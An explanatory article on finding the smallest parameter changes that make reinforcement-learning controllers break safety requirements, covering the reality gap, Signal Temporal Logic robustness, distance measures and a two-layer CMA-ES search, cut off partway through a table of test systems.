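# Finding small parameter changes that make reinforcement learning controllers fail

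## Controllers trained in simulation and the parameters that can change

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. Instead of writing rules for steering a car or balancing a pole, an engineer defines a score, and a training algorithm adjusts a program as it acts in a simulated copy of the system until the score stops rising. The resulting controller can keep the simulated system safe in run after run, then break a safety requirement when a physical quantity, such as the mass of a part or the response of the steering, differs slightly from its value in the simulator. Researchers have built methods that look for such differences before the controller is used on a real machine. It is often easy to find some difference that causes a failure, but harder and more useful to find the smallest one.

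### How training makes a controller

These controllers operate cyber-physical systems, in which software and physical parts interact over time. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) lists robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers as examples. To apply reinforcement learning to such a system, researchers describe it as a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions whose outcomes can be random. The model has a set of states S (a car's state might include its position, heading and speed) and a set of actions A, the commands that the system accepts. A transition function T gives the probability T(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. A distribution I gives the probability of starting in each state, and a reward function R assigns a number to each state.

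The controller, called a policy in machine learning and written π, maps each state to an action. A run starts in state s₀, the controller outputs a₀ = π(s₀), the system moves to a state s₁ with the probabilities in T, the controller outputs a₁ = π(s₁), and so on. This sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes earlier rewards count more than later ones. After training, the policy is fixed and always gives the same action in the same state, so two runs can differ only because of their starting states or chance in the system.

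This kind of trial and error is poorly suited to physical machines. Gronauer (2022) explains in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* that real data are too expensive for a robot to learn from scratch, and that a failure may break the robot or harm its surroundings. A crash in a simulator does no physical damage, and the training algorithm can learn from it. Gronauer's software is a free collection of 16 simulated tasks for training controllers under safety limits. One of them, CarRun, has since been used to test searches for small harmful changes.

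In CarRun, a four-wheeled car modelled on the MIT Racecar, a small research vehicle, drives down an avenue between two boundaries. Seven numbers describe the car's own state, and each action sets a target wheel velocity and a target steering angle. The car earns reward for running down the avenue. It can pass through the boundaries without a collision, but the simulator assigns a cost when it does, and a further cost when it exceeds a speed limit. Gronauer trained his own CarRun controllers for 200 rounds of 32,000 simulation steps, or 6.4 million steps in all. A single run lasts at most 500 steps, so each controller drove the avenue at least 12,800 times.

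Reward and safety conflict strongly in this task. Gronauer trained one controller with an algorithm that ignored the costs, and it incurred 19.4 times the permitted cost. The two safety-aware algorithms that met the limit earned only 23 per cent of that controller's reward. A controller that collects as much reward as the limits allow will probably drive fairly close to them.

His limit also applied to the average total cost per run, which had to stay at or below 25, so a controller could pass while sometimes crossing a boundary. In *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) set a stricter requirement for the same task. At every moment of every run, the car's sideways position must stay within the boundaries and its speed below the limit. They write this requirement in Signal Temporal Logic, a formal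 language for requirements on signals over time, and a single run that breaks it counts as a failure.

### The gap between simulator and machine

A simulator needs values for mass, inertia, friction and air resistance. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes these values as hard to set accurately and lists contact between bodies as another large source of error. Engineers call the whole difference between the simulated and the real system the reality gap.

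Motors and gears also make a real robot behave differently from its simulation. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of robotic grasping, lists play between gear teeth, friction that holds a joint until the force on it is large enough, delays in the motor's response and an imprecise relation between electric current and torque. If the simulation omits these effects, the commands a controller learned there produce different forces on the real robot. Making the simulator more accurate is not a complete remedy, because training also needs it to run fast. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) notes that many simulation pipelines simplify contact and advance time in coarse steps. The resulting motion can look right without matching the physics of the real machine.

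An engineer can find a gap between simulated and real dynamics by replaying the same sequence of commands in the simulator and on the hardware and comparing the responses. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends this test and lists overshoot, sluggish tracking and unexpected slipping as typical symptoms. It also warns that the gap grows when the controller runs in a closed loop, where each action depends on the state produced by the last one. Unlike a replayed sequence, a controller reacts to errors, and a reaction based on the wrong physics may push the next state further off. Feedback can also correct errors, so a controller keeps working under many changes it wasn't trained for, but it is hard to guess which ones from the outside.

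Reinforcement learning is particularly vulnerable to parameter changes because training rewards a policy for its performance under one transition function and does not penalise behaviour that would be disastrous under a slightly different one. According to *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a policy may even learn to exploit its simulator's inaccuracies. Zhang and colleagues describe the same tendency as overfitting to the parameter values used in training. Varying the training runs helps only with the properties that are varied. Gronauer, for instance, shuffles the layout of the simulated world at the start of each run to discourage overfitting, but the car stays the same, so the controller gains no experience of a car that steers differently. The common remedy is to randomise the physical parameters during training.

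### The same controller in a changed CarRun

Measuring the full reality gap is difficult, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a few system parameters, which are adjustable numbers that fix the system's dynamics for a whole run. The nominal parameters, δ₀, are the values for which the engineer designed or trained the controller. Any other setting δ is a deviation, and it is a violating deviation if at least one run under it breaks the safety requirement. In the notation above, a deviation replaces the transition function T and may also replace the distribution of starting states, but it leaves π unchanged.

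CarRun has two such parameters, a turn multiplier and a speed multiplier, which scale the controller's steering and speed commands. They represent actuation faults. For example, a larger speed multiplier makes the car accelerate harder on the same command. The nominal values are 20.0 and 0.5, and the 20.0 most likely belongs to speed. Zhang and colleagues label it the turn multiplier at one point, but their appendix lists speed before steering. The documentation for *Racecar*, a similar car in Safety-Gymnasium, also supports that order, with a speed range of −20 to 20 and a steering range of −0.785 to 0.785.

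At the nominal values, the controller drives the car down the avenue, and the car's sideways position stays below the threshold in every trajectory that Zhang and colleagues plot. With different multipliers and the same controller, the car behaves erratically and crosses the boundary in at least one run. Suppose, for example, that the controller has learned that a steering output of 0.2 brings the car gently back to the middle. With a larger turn multiplier, the same output turns the wheels further, and the car crosses the middle at a steeper angle than the controller encountered in training. The multiplier then amplifies the controller's next correction as well.

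*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gives an example using Cart-Pole. In this standard exercise, a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it left or right. With a 1 kg cart and a push of 10 newtons, the pole stays up. When the push rises to 20 newtons with the same cart, the same controller lets the pole swing too far and fall.

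In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues also compare learned controllers with classical ones, which engineers derive from control theory. They divided each two-parameter range into a 20-by-20 grid of settings and searched for the worst run at each setting. For classical controllers, the safety margin often declined smoothly as the parameters moved from a safe region to an unsafe one, whereas for learned controllers it tended to drop suddenly. In a water-tank system, for example, a learned controller went from meeting its requirement to breaking it near one inflow rate. The researchers present this as a side observation that needs further study, and they tested too few systems to establish a general rule. If the pattern holds more widely, a comfortable margin at the nominal values is weak evidence of the margin at nearby values, which engineers would have to test directly.

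A few multipliers cannot represent every difference between a simulator and a real machine. For example, a delay in the steering motor is not a change in steering gain, so a search over the two CarRun parameters will not test it unless someone adds delay as a third parameter.

### Four things a tester can change

Besides changing fixed system parameters, a tester can alter a simulated run in three ways. The tester can keep the car's physics the same and choose its initial state, for example by starting it nearer a boundary or at an angle to the avenue. The tester can also add disturbances that vary within a run, such as a gust of wind at step 40 and a different one at step 41. Finally, the tester can corrupt the sensor readings so that the controller receives the wrong coordinates for the car.

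The search for small violating deviations concerns the fixed parameters, but it borrows several methods that researchers built for the other three. Corso and colleagues, for example, formulate safety testing as choosing a disturbance for each time step while the system itself stays fixed, which makes the number of possible scenarios enormous. A deviation in CarRun consists of two numbers chosen once, so the space is far smaller. However, judging a single deviation can take many runs, because it may be harmless from one starting position and harmful from another.

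The division between system parameters and signals depends more on whether a quantity changes during the run than on its physical cause. A constant sensor error can be a system parameter, and so can a wind setting that applies to the whole run. Zhang and colleagues include both in their 2023 benchmark. In one of its systems, a model of an engine's fuel control released by Toyota, the pedal position and engine speed are signals that change from moment to moment, and a conventional test searches over them. The deviations are errors in the air-flow and air-to-fuel sensors. Zhang and colleagues set these errors once and keep them constant.

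### Searching for a counterexample

Formal verification means proving that a system meets its requirement under every condition considered. Falsification is the more modest task of finding one simulated run that breaks the requirement. It suits safety requirements, which state that a certain bad event never happens, because one finite trajectory in which the event happens refutes them. Corso and colleagues contrast these with claims that some good event will eventually happen, which no single finite run can refute because the event might still come later.

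A proof requires a mathematical model of the system, and it often becomes unmanageable for large systems because it must cover every possible execution. Falsification can treat the system as a black box, which Corso and colleagues define as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. The tester chooses the conditions, runs the simulation and inspects the trajectory. However, a search that finds no counterexample does not prove that none exists. Each further run may increase confidence, but the system can still fail in an untried setting.

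Zhang and colleagues assume that the transition function is unknown and use only the simulator's output, partly because neural networks can be hard to analyze. Corso and colleagues note that analysts can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions of weights are generally too large. Controllers for tasks like CarRun can be tiny, though. For example, Gronauer used networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The greater obstacle is probably that a proof about CarRun would have to cover the network together with a physics engine, the car's wheels and contacts, and the randomness in the system, over as many as 500 steps. Using only the simulator's output also lets one search program work with classical and learned controllers and with several simulation packages.

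Falsification was developed for testing cyber-physical systems, well before learned controllers were common in them. Two widely used tools, S-TaLiRo and Breach, take a simulation model and a requirement in temporal logic. They score each trajectory by how close it comes to breaking the requirement and use the score to choose the next initial state or input signal. Breach and a Python version of S-TaLiRo can also search for parameter values under which a requirement holds. Zhang and colleagues combine these two tasks by looking for parameter values under which some initial state or input leads to a violation. They found that existing tools accept a custom objective that includes the size of the parameter change, but have no separate parameter search designed to keep that change small.

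### Why small changes matter most

Without a preference for small changes, finding failures is trivial, because pushing a parameter to the end of its range is often enough to cause one. For example, a car with a turn multiplier of zero cannot steer, so no controller can keep it inside the avenue if it starts at an angle. Zhang and colleagues think such extreme failures give a designer little insight, because nobody designed the controller to withstand them.

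They argue that a deviation close to the nominal values is more likely to occur in practice. Making a controller more tolerant takes considerable resources, so the designer should deal with the likely failures first. A small violating deviation can also help define the operating range for a monitor, a program that tracks the machine's parameters during use and raises an alarm when they drift towards a region known to be unsafe.

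The argument from likelihood reasonably assumes that parameter values closer to nominal are more likely. Corso and colleagues treat the search for the most likely failure as a separate task, which requires a probability model of the disturbances, drawn from data or expert knowledge. Without such a model, closeness to the nominal values serves as a substitute for likelihood. This works badly when an engineer knows some parameters much more precisely than others. If a car's mass is known to within 1 per cent and its tyres' grip only to within 30 per cent, a violation at 20 per cent less grip is more worrying than one at 5 per cent extra mass, even though the change is larger, because only the grip value is within the known range.

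## Measuring safety and the size of a change

A search for the smallest violating deviation must measure, for each setting it tries, how close the controlled system comes to breaking its requirement and how far the setting is from the nominal one. Zhang and colleagues measure the first with Signal Temporal Logic (STL) and the second with straight-line distance. The choice of either measure can change which failure counts as the smallest.

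### Scoring a single run

An STL formula describes a signal s, which gives the values of one or more quantities at each time t. In CarRun, s(t) contains the car's sideways position y and its speed v. The simplest formula is a predicate, an inequality of the form μ(s(t)) > 0. For example, |y| < C₁ becomes C₁ − |y| > 0. Larger formulas combine predicates using "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and three time operators. "Always" (□) requires a formula to hold at every moment of an interval, and "eventually" (◇) requires it to hold at at least one moment. "φ until ψ", written φ U ψ, requires ψ to be true at some moment in the interval and φ to hold until then.

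The CarRun requirement is □(|y| < C₁ ∧ |v| < C₂), where C₁ and C₂ are constants and "always" covers the whole run. Other requirements include time limits. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) lists the formulas used in a yearly competition of falsification tools. One of them, □[0,20] v < 120, keeps a vehicle's speed below 120 for the first 20 seconds. Another, □[0,70] ◇[0,30] (y₅ − y₄ ≥ 15), concerns the last two cars in a chain of five. From every moment in the first 70 seconds, the difference between their positions must be at least 15 at some point within the next 30 seconds. Zhang and colleagues chose STL partly because a reward function cannot directly encode requirements with time limits, such as that a vehicle must stop within 3 seconds.

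When a formula is only true or false, every safe run gets the same result, so the result can't guide a search toward failure. The STL robustness value, written ρ(φ, s, t), is a number that shows whether a run satisfies the formula and by what margin. Its definition follows the structure of the formula, starting from the predicates.

| Formula | STL robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| predicate μ | μ(s(t)) |
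| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, s, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, s, t) and ρ(ψ, s, t) |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, s, t) and ρ(ψ, s, t) |
| □[a,b] φ | the lowest ρ(φ, s, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the highest ρ(φ, s, t′) for t′ between t + a and t + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each t₁ between t + a and t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, s, t₁) and the lowest ρ(φ, s, t₂) for t₂ between t and t₁; then take the highest of these results |

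Suppose that C₁ is 2 metres, C₂ is 3 metres per second, and an imaginary car passes through five states.

| Time | y | v | Room to the boundary | Room to the speed limit | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

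The "and" takes the smaller margin in each row, and the "always" takes the lowest number in the last column, so the run scores 0.3. If y and v each change by less than 0.3 at every step, the car still meets the requirement. If y had reached 2.1 at time 3, the run would have scored −0.1.

To apply the rule for "until" to the same run, suppose that the car must stay below the speed limit until it passes a finishing line, and that it is 1 metre past the line at time 3. The smallest speed margin up to then is 0.4, at time 2, so time 3 gives the smaller of 1 and 0.4, which is 0.4. Waiting until time 4 does not give a higher value, because the margin of 0.4 at time 2 still counts, so the value for the run is 0.4.

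### What the minimum leaves out

A second car that stays 1.7 metres from the centre throughout the run, at a speed of 1, would also score 0.3. It is near the boundary the whole time, while the first car approaches it only once, but they score the same because the minimum depends only on the worst instant.

The minimum also compares quantities in different units. At time 2, the speed margin of 0.4 metres per second is smaller than the position margin of 0.9 metres. In kilometres per hour, the speed margin is 1.44, so the position margin becomes the smaller one. Changing units never turns a safe run into an unsafe one, but it can change which quantity a search pushes towards its limit.

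A more awkward competition formula requires that if the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed stays below 35 for the first 4 seconds. In STL, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", and its score is the larger of the two parts' scores. If the engine reaches 3,200 revolutions per minute, the first part scores 200, so the whole formula scores at least 200 however fast the vehicle goes. The vehicle's speed has no effect on the score until the search has brought the engine speed down to near 3,000.

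Developers of falsification tools have looked for better ways to guide the search. Khandait and colleagues describe how, in the 2026 competition, a tool called ATheNA combined the automatic STL value with scores that engineers wrote by hand for each requirement. For two of the four gear-shift requirements, its developers gave the automatic value a weight of zero. A vehicle is either in a given gear or not, so the value probably gave little indication of how close a run came to a violation. Another tool, CRLFal, scores each part of a run by how much the system's current behaviour contributes to a violation.

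Averaging over time would separate the two imaginary cars. The first car's five margins have a mean of 0.88, against 0.3 for the car that stays near the boundary. But a plain mean can hide a violation. If y reaches 2.1 at time 3, the mean is still 0.80. Some averaged versions of STL avoid this by treating safe and unsafe runs differently. If every margin is positive, they add 1 to each, take the geometric mean and subtract 1, which gives 0.81 for the first car. If any margin is negative, they set the positive ones to zero and average the result, so the run in which y reaches 2.1 scores −0.02 and counts as a failure. Zhang and colleagues name mean and cumulative versions of STL as possible replacements for the standard value but report no experiments with them. *RTAMT* (Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković, 2025) presents a monitoring library that supports several notions of the robustness value,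 including one that treats a system's inputs and outputs differently.

### From one run to a controller's tolerance

A controller can produce many trajectories under the same parameters, so a definition of safety has to cover all of them. Zhang and colleagues start with a parametric system, which is a family of Markov decision processes. Each parameter setting δ gives one process M^δ with transition function T^δ. They write M^δ‖π for the system controlled by policy π, and L(M^δ‖π) for the set of all trajectories it can produce.

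The controlled system strictly satisfies a requirement φ if every trajectory in L(M^δ‖π) has an STL robustness value of at least zero. In that case, the controller tolerates the deviation δ. The lowest value over all trajectories therefore decides the matter, and Zhang and colleagues call it the system evaluation function:

Γ(M^δ, π, φ) = min { ρ(φ, s_σ, 0) : σ ∈ L(M^δ‖π) },

where s_σ is the signal of states in trajectory σ. The deviation is a violating one exactly when Γ is negative. A car that touches the boundary without crossing it scores zero and passes, although the formula |y| < C₁ is then strictly false. This makes no practical difference in a simulation with decimal numbers.

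The tolerance of the controller is the maximal set Δ of deviations that it tolerates, which is the set of all tolerated deviations because the definition tests each one separately. This set may have holes or consist of several separate regions, so an engineer cannot always summarise it with a single limit such as "changes of up to 10 per cent". In their 2023 preprint, Zhang and colleagues called the same set the controller's robustness, which readers could easily confuse with the STL robustness value of a single run.

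Computing the whole set would require proving that no trajectory breaks the requirement at any tolerated setting, and simulations of a black-box system cannot prove this. There are also infinitely many settings, and because the set has an irregular shape, a setting between two safe ones may be unsafe. A grid gives only a rough picture and takes a lot of computation. The 20-by-20 maps in the preprint needed 400 searches for a worst-case trajectory, and the four-parameter version of Cart-Pole would need 160,000 at the same resolution.

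### One bad run or a share of bad runs

Strict satisfaction does not depend on how often a failure occurs. Suppose a controller drives the car 1,000 times under some deviation, and 990 runs score 0.5 while 10 score −0.2. The controller fails the strict test. It would pass a probabilistic test that requires at least 95 per cent of runs to be safe, but fail one that requires 99.9 per cent. It would also pass a test of the expected STL robustness value, because the average over the runs is 0.493.

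In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues concede that the strict definition is "rather restrictive". They suggest that the expected value might be more practical, since some trajectories may be so unlikely that protecting the controller against them is not worthwhile. But as the example shows, comfortable margins in most runs can cancel out violations in a few when they are averaged. Requiring a minimum probability of safety avoids this problem. In their 2024 paper, they mention such probabilistic guarantees as an extension and leave them to future work.

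The choice of definition also affects which deviation counts as the smallest. If one deviation at a distance of 0.10 causes a failure once in a million runs, and another at 0.15 causes a failure in half of all runs, the strict definition selects the first, though most engineers would want to know about the second. If random disturbances have no upper limit, the strict tolerance may be empty even at the nominal parameters, because some gust can always push the car out of the avenue.

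However, the strict definition is much easier to test against. A single simulated violation shows that the controller is unsafe, and the tester can look for one by deliberately choosing difficult starting positions. Runs chosen this way don't show how often the controller would fail in normal use. A probabilistic test needs runs drawn from a realistic distribution of starting states and disturbances, and enough of them to put a statistical bound on the failure rate. It also needs the simulator's probabilities to be right, whereas the strict test only needs the simulator to be right about which trajectories are possible.

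### The two search problems

Since computing the tolerance is infeasible, Zhang and colleagues try to refute an estimate of it. Tolerance falsification starts from a set Δ̂ of deviations that the controller is thought to handle, and searches for any δ in Δ̂ under which some trajectory has a negative STL robustness value. One way to do this is to minimise Γ over Δ̂ and stop when Γ falls below zero.

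Minimum tolerance falsification adds a preference for small changes:

minimise ‖δ − δ₀‖ₚ over δ ∈ Δ̂, subject to Γ(M^δ, π, φ) < 0.

The symbol ‖·‖ₚ stands for a family of distance measures. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use p = 2, which gives straight-line distance. The problem only makes sense if the controller is safe at δ₀, because otherwise the answer is a change of size zero.

An engineer who knew the exact minimum distance to a violating deviation would know that every closer deviation in Δ̂ is safe. A search gives only an upper limit on this distance, because it may miss a smaller violating deviation. An exact minimum also may not exist. If Γ varies smoothly, the violating deviations approach an edge where Γ is zero, and the edge itself counts as safe. In practice, a violating deviation very close to the edge is good enough.

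The two parts of the problem conflict, because moving towards δ₀ usually raises Γ and makes a violation less likely. Evaluating Γ at one setting requires a search for the worst trajectory, so Zhang and colleagues classify the whole problem as bi-level optimisation, in which one search runs inside another. Their two-layer algorithm has the same structure.

The choice of Δ̂ can determine whether a search finds a violation. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues tested a classical and a learned controller for Toyota's engine fuel control and found no violation with either. They explain that the system is always safe within the range of sensor errors that Toyota specified. We cannot tell from this result how far beyond that range the controllers would remain safe.

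### Working out a distance in CarRun

The two CarRun parameters, most likely speed and steering, have very different scales, with nominal values δ₀ = [20.0, 0.5]. Zhang and colleagues compare two deviations, δ₁ = [16.566, 0.409] and δ₂ = [15.136, 0.447]. The first lowers the parameters by 17 and 18 per cent, and the second by 24 and 11 per cent. The lowest STL robustness values found were 0.130 for δ₁ and 0.125 for δ₂, both positive, so the search found no violation under either deviation.

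Without any scaling, the distance from δ₀ to δ₁ is √(3.434² + 0.091²) = 3.435. The second parameter, the steering multiplier, contributes almost nothing to this, and even reducing it to zero would change it by only 0.5. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a normalised distance, and report 0.190 for δ₁ and 0.184 for δ₂. They do not write out the scaling. If they divided each difference by the width of that parameter's range, the two reported distances give two equations for the two unknown widths, which are then about 30.2 and 0.598.

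The round numbers 30 and 0.6 fit well as range widths. For δ₁, the scaled differences are 3.434 / 30 = 0.114 and 0.091 / 0.6 = 0.152, and √(0.114² + 0.152²) is 0.190. For δ₂, they are 0.162 and 0.088, which give 0.185. Rounding in the published parameter values can account for any mismatch in the last digit. If the nominal values lie in the middle, the ranges run from 5 to 35 and from 0.2 to 0.8. The furthest corner would then be √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71, from the nominal setting. None of the preprint's two-parameter distances exceeds 0.71, which offers some support for this reading. The ranges are still inferred, so anyone repeating the experiment should check them against the code that Zhang and colleagues released as STL-Robustness.

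On this scale, δ₂ is slightly smaller than δ₁. Other reasonable scales reverse the order.

| How each difference is scaled | Size of δ₁ | Size of δ₂ |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 3.435 | 4.864 |
| Divided by widths of 30 and 0.6 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Divided by widths of 30 and 1.2 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Divided by the nominal values, 20 and 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.265 |

Widening the steering range makes δ₁ the smaller deviation, even though the car and the controller stay the same. Replacing straight-line distance with p = ∞, which counts only the largest scaled difference, also makes δ₁ the smaller one, at 0.152 compared with 0.162 for δ₂. The order changes easily because the two deviations are close in size, but a search for a minimum has to make such close comparisons. The scaling also prevents comparisons between systems. If the smallest violation is at 0.02 in one system and at 0.26 in another,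 the first controller is not necessarily more fragile, because the two distances are fractions of different ranges.

An engineer can make the scale meaningful by basing it on measured uncertainty. If the parameter errors are independent and normally distributed around the nominal values, dividing each difference by that parameter's standard deviation ensures that a smaller distance always means a more likely setting. Scaling by ranges chosen for convenience doesn't guarantee this.

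### When different parameters give the same behaviour

Straight-line distance has a second fault, even with well-chosen ranges. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in their preprint that if the mass of the cart in Cart-Pole and the force of the push change together, the distance may be large while the dynamics remain similar. The cart's acceleration is roughly the force divided by the mass, so a 2 kg cart pushed with 20 newtons moves much like the nominal 1 kg cart pushed with 10 newtons. Doubling the force alone made the pole fall, yet doubling both counts as the larger change because straight-line distance adds the change in mass to the change in force.

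The researchers propose to explore the Wasserstein distance, which compares the behaviour of two systems instead of their parameters. It measures the least work needed to turn one probability distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Suppose one steering command moves the nominal car sideways by 0.10, 0.12 or 0.14 metres with equal probability, and the changed car by 0.13, 0.15 or 0.17 metres. Each third of the probability moves 0.03 metres, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.03 metres.

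To compare whole systems, an engineer would calculate this distance between the next-state distributions T^δ₀(s, a, ·) and T^δ(s, a, ·) for many pairs of state s and action a, then take the average or the maximum as the size of the deviation. The heavier cart with the stronger push would correctly get a small deviation.

Measuring the size of a change this way could require a lot of simulation. The transition function is unknown, so the engineer has to estimate each distribution from simulated steps, and the simulator must be able to start from any chosen state. With 1,000 combinations and 100 samples of each, one candidate deviation requires 100,000 steps, the equivalent of 200 full CarRun runs. Zhang and colleagues allow 100 runs to find the worst trajectory at each deviation, so measuring the size of a change would take twice as many steps as testing its safety. Calculating parameter distance,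 by comparison, takes a single line of arithmetic. The estimates also improve slowly when the state has many dimensions. If the randomness affects all seven numbers that describe the car, halving the error can take about 128 times as many samples. If the simulator's steps had no randomness, one sample per combination would be enough.

The Wasserstein distance also requires a choice of scale, since the engineer must decide how many metres of position count as much as one metre per second of speed. It doesn't measure likelihood either, because a common, small error in one parameter may change the motion far more than a rare, large, coordinated change in two. Parameter distance scaled by measured uncertainty is probably the better guide to which failures to fix first. A distance between dynamics is more useful for recognising that several violating deviations are the same physical problem.

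## The two-layer search for the smallest violating change

Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest violating deviation with one search nested inside another. The upper layer searches over deviations. For each candidate deviation, the lower layer searches the changed system for the trajectory with the lowest STL robustness value. Other researchers had already used two-layer searches for falsification, but they were looking for failures of a single system with fixed parameters.

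### One pass through the algorithm

The algorithm repeats five steps until it has used up its simulation budget, the number of simulator runs it may use:

1. Choose a batch of deviations from Δ̂, the set under test. In the preprint, the first batch is random.
2. For each deviation δ, set the simulator's parameters to δ and leave the controller as it is.
3. Search the starting states or input signals of that system for the lowest STL robustness value, γ.
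4. Give the deviation a score v = f(δ, γ).
5. Update the best deviation found so far, and use the scores to choose the next batch.

In CarRun, for example, the upper layer might propose a speed multiplier of 17 and a steering multiplier of 0.45. The program sets both values in the simulator, and the lower layer simulates the car from different starting states. If the worst run it finds has a margin of 0.04, γ is 0.04 and the deviation counts as safe.

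In the 2024 experiments, each search ran 100 simulations for each of 100 deviations, or 10,000 in total. A CarRun simulation lasts at most 500 steps, so one search can take 5 million steps, not far short of the 6.4 million that Gronauer used to train a controller for the same task. Simulation accounts for nearly all the running time.

A conventional falsification tool stops at the first violation. In their preprint, Zhang and colleagues let the lower layer continue, because the depth of a violation can direct the upper layer to regions where failures are more likely. An engineer who only wants to know whether a deviation is safe doesn't need these extra simulations. If the tenth of 100 runs breaks the requirement, the other 90 can't change the verdict and could be used to test another deviation.

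### How CMA-ES chooses the next batch

Both layers use CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, which Hansen and Ostermeier introduced in 1996. It needs only the scores of the points it tries, so it works with a black-box simulator, which does not supply the slope of the score that many other optimisers need.

CMA-ES draws its candidates from a Gaussian distribution, which we can picture as a cloud of points. The cloud has a centre m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C that determines its shape. Each candidate is

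xᵢ = m + σyᵢ,

where yᵢ is a random vector from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C. The algorithm scores the candidates, ranks them from best to worst, and moves m to a weighted average of the better half. With the usual settings, a search over two parameters draws six candidates per round and gives the best three weights of about 0.64, 0.28 and 0.08.

Suppose the centre is at (0.20, 0.20), where the numbers are scaled changes in speed and steering, and σ is 0.10. The top three candidates, from best to worst, are (0.30, 0.10), (0.26, 0.16) and (0.18, 0.20). Their weighted average is (0.28, 0.12), so the next batch will tend to have a larger speed change and a smaller steering change.

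The algorithm then adapts the shape of the cloud:

C ← (1 − c₁ − c_μ)C + c₁ppᵀ + c_μ Σ wᵢyᵢyᵢᵀ.

Here wᵢ are the weights of the best candidates, p is a running record of the centre's recent moves, and c₁ and c_μ are small numbers that control how quickly the shape changes. In the example, the two best candidates both had a larger speed change and a smaller steering change than the old centre. The sum therefore has a negative off-diagonal entry, which stretches the cloud along the diagonal where one change grows as the other shrinks. If the boundary between safe and unsafe settings runs along that diagonal, the search can sample later candidates along it.

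The step size σ depends on how the centre has been moving. When successive moves point in roughly the same direction, σ increases, because longer steps would have covered the distance faster. When the moves cancel each other out, σ decreases, because the centre is probably circling a good point.

CMA-ES uses the scores only to rank candidates, so multiplying every score by ten has no effect on the search. If all candidates have the same score, the ranking is arbitrary and the cloud of candidates drifts randomly. With six candidates per round, a budget of 100 deviations allows only about 16 rounds, which isn't many for learning the shape of an irregular boundary.

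The software offers other methods for the upper layer, including random sampling, an ant colony algorithm and the multi-objective genetic algorithm NSGA-II. Zhang and colleagues chose CMA-ES because it outperformed the other evolutionary methods in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures for these experiments.

### Combining distance and safety in one score

The function f determines which deviations the upper layer favours, but neither the preprint nor the 2024 paper gives a formula for it when plain CMA-ES runs that layer. In the preprint, Zhang and colleagues state the objective as a constrained problem, minimising distance subject to a violation, but do not explain how to score a deviation that causes no violation. In 2024 they describe the score only as a measure of a deviation's quality, such as whether it causes a violation and lies close to the nominal parameters. Anyone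 repeating the experiment would have to take the formula from their released code.

One workable choice is to score each violating deviation by its distance and each safe one by 10 + γ. Distances in the two-parameter problems do not exceed about 0.71, so this score ranks every violation above every safe deviation. It orders violations by distance and safe deviations by how close they come to failing. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so it would behave the same if the 10 were 1,000.

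Scoring by γ alone would push the search towards the most severe failure, which may be far from the nominal parameters. The published minimum distances would still be meaningful, because Zhang and colleagues calculate them from all the violations found.

Existing falsification tools can attempt the same task with a single search over deviations and starting states together. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues tested this one-layer approach in *Breach*, Verimag's toolbox for Matlab and Simulink models, and in *PSY-TaLiRo*, a Python toolbox by Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues in which users can replace any component. In both tools, the baseline minimised the sum of the normalised distance and the STL robustness value instead of the usual objective.

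This sum can rank deviations in the wrong order, as three invented deviations show.

| Deviation | Distance | Lowest STL robustness value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very near, safe | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Near, barely violating | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| Far, badly violating | 0.60 | −0.90 | −0.30 |

The near violation, at distance 0.10, is the one the engineer wants, but it has the worst score of the three. If we multiply the distance by a weight w, the near violation beats the far one only when w is above 1.76 and beats the safe deviation only when w is below 0.625, so no weight puts it first. Scoring violations by distance and safe deviations by 10 + γ gives the right order, with 0.10 for the near violation, 0.60 for the far one and 10.03 for the safe one.

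Zhang and colleagues report that, in their results, the one-layer search fails to find small deviations that barely violate the requirement, because such deviations have a larger total. However, the sum causes this problem, and a one-layer search could also rank violations by distance.

A one-layer search can also miss failures because each simulation tests one deviation from one starting state, and a better score would not fix this. Suppose a deviation causes a failure from only 5 per cent of starting states. A single run from a random start will miss the failure 95 per cent of the time, and the optimiser will then treat the deviation as safe and may move away from it. One hundred independent random starts would miss it only 0.6 per cent of the time. A two-layer search therefore avoids most of these mistakes, but it runs 100 simulations even for deviations that one run could have ruled out.

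### The test systems

The 2024 comparison covers six systems, each with a learned controller.

| System | Safety requirement | Parameters that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | The pole's angle and the cart's distance from the origin stay within limits | Mass of the cart, mass and length of the pole, force of the push |
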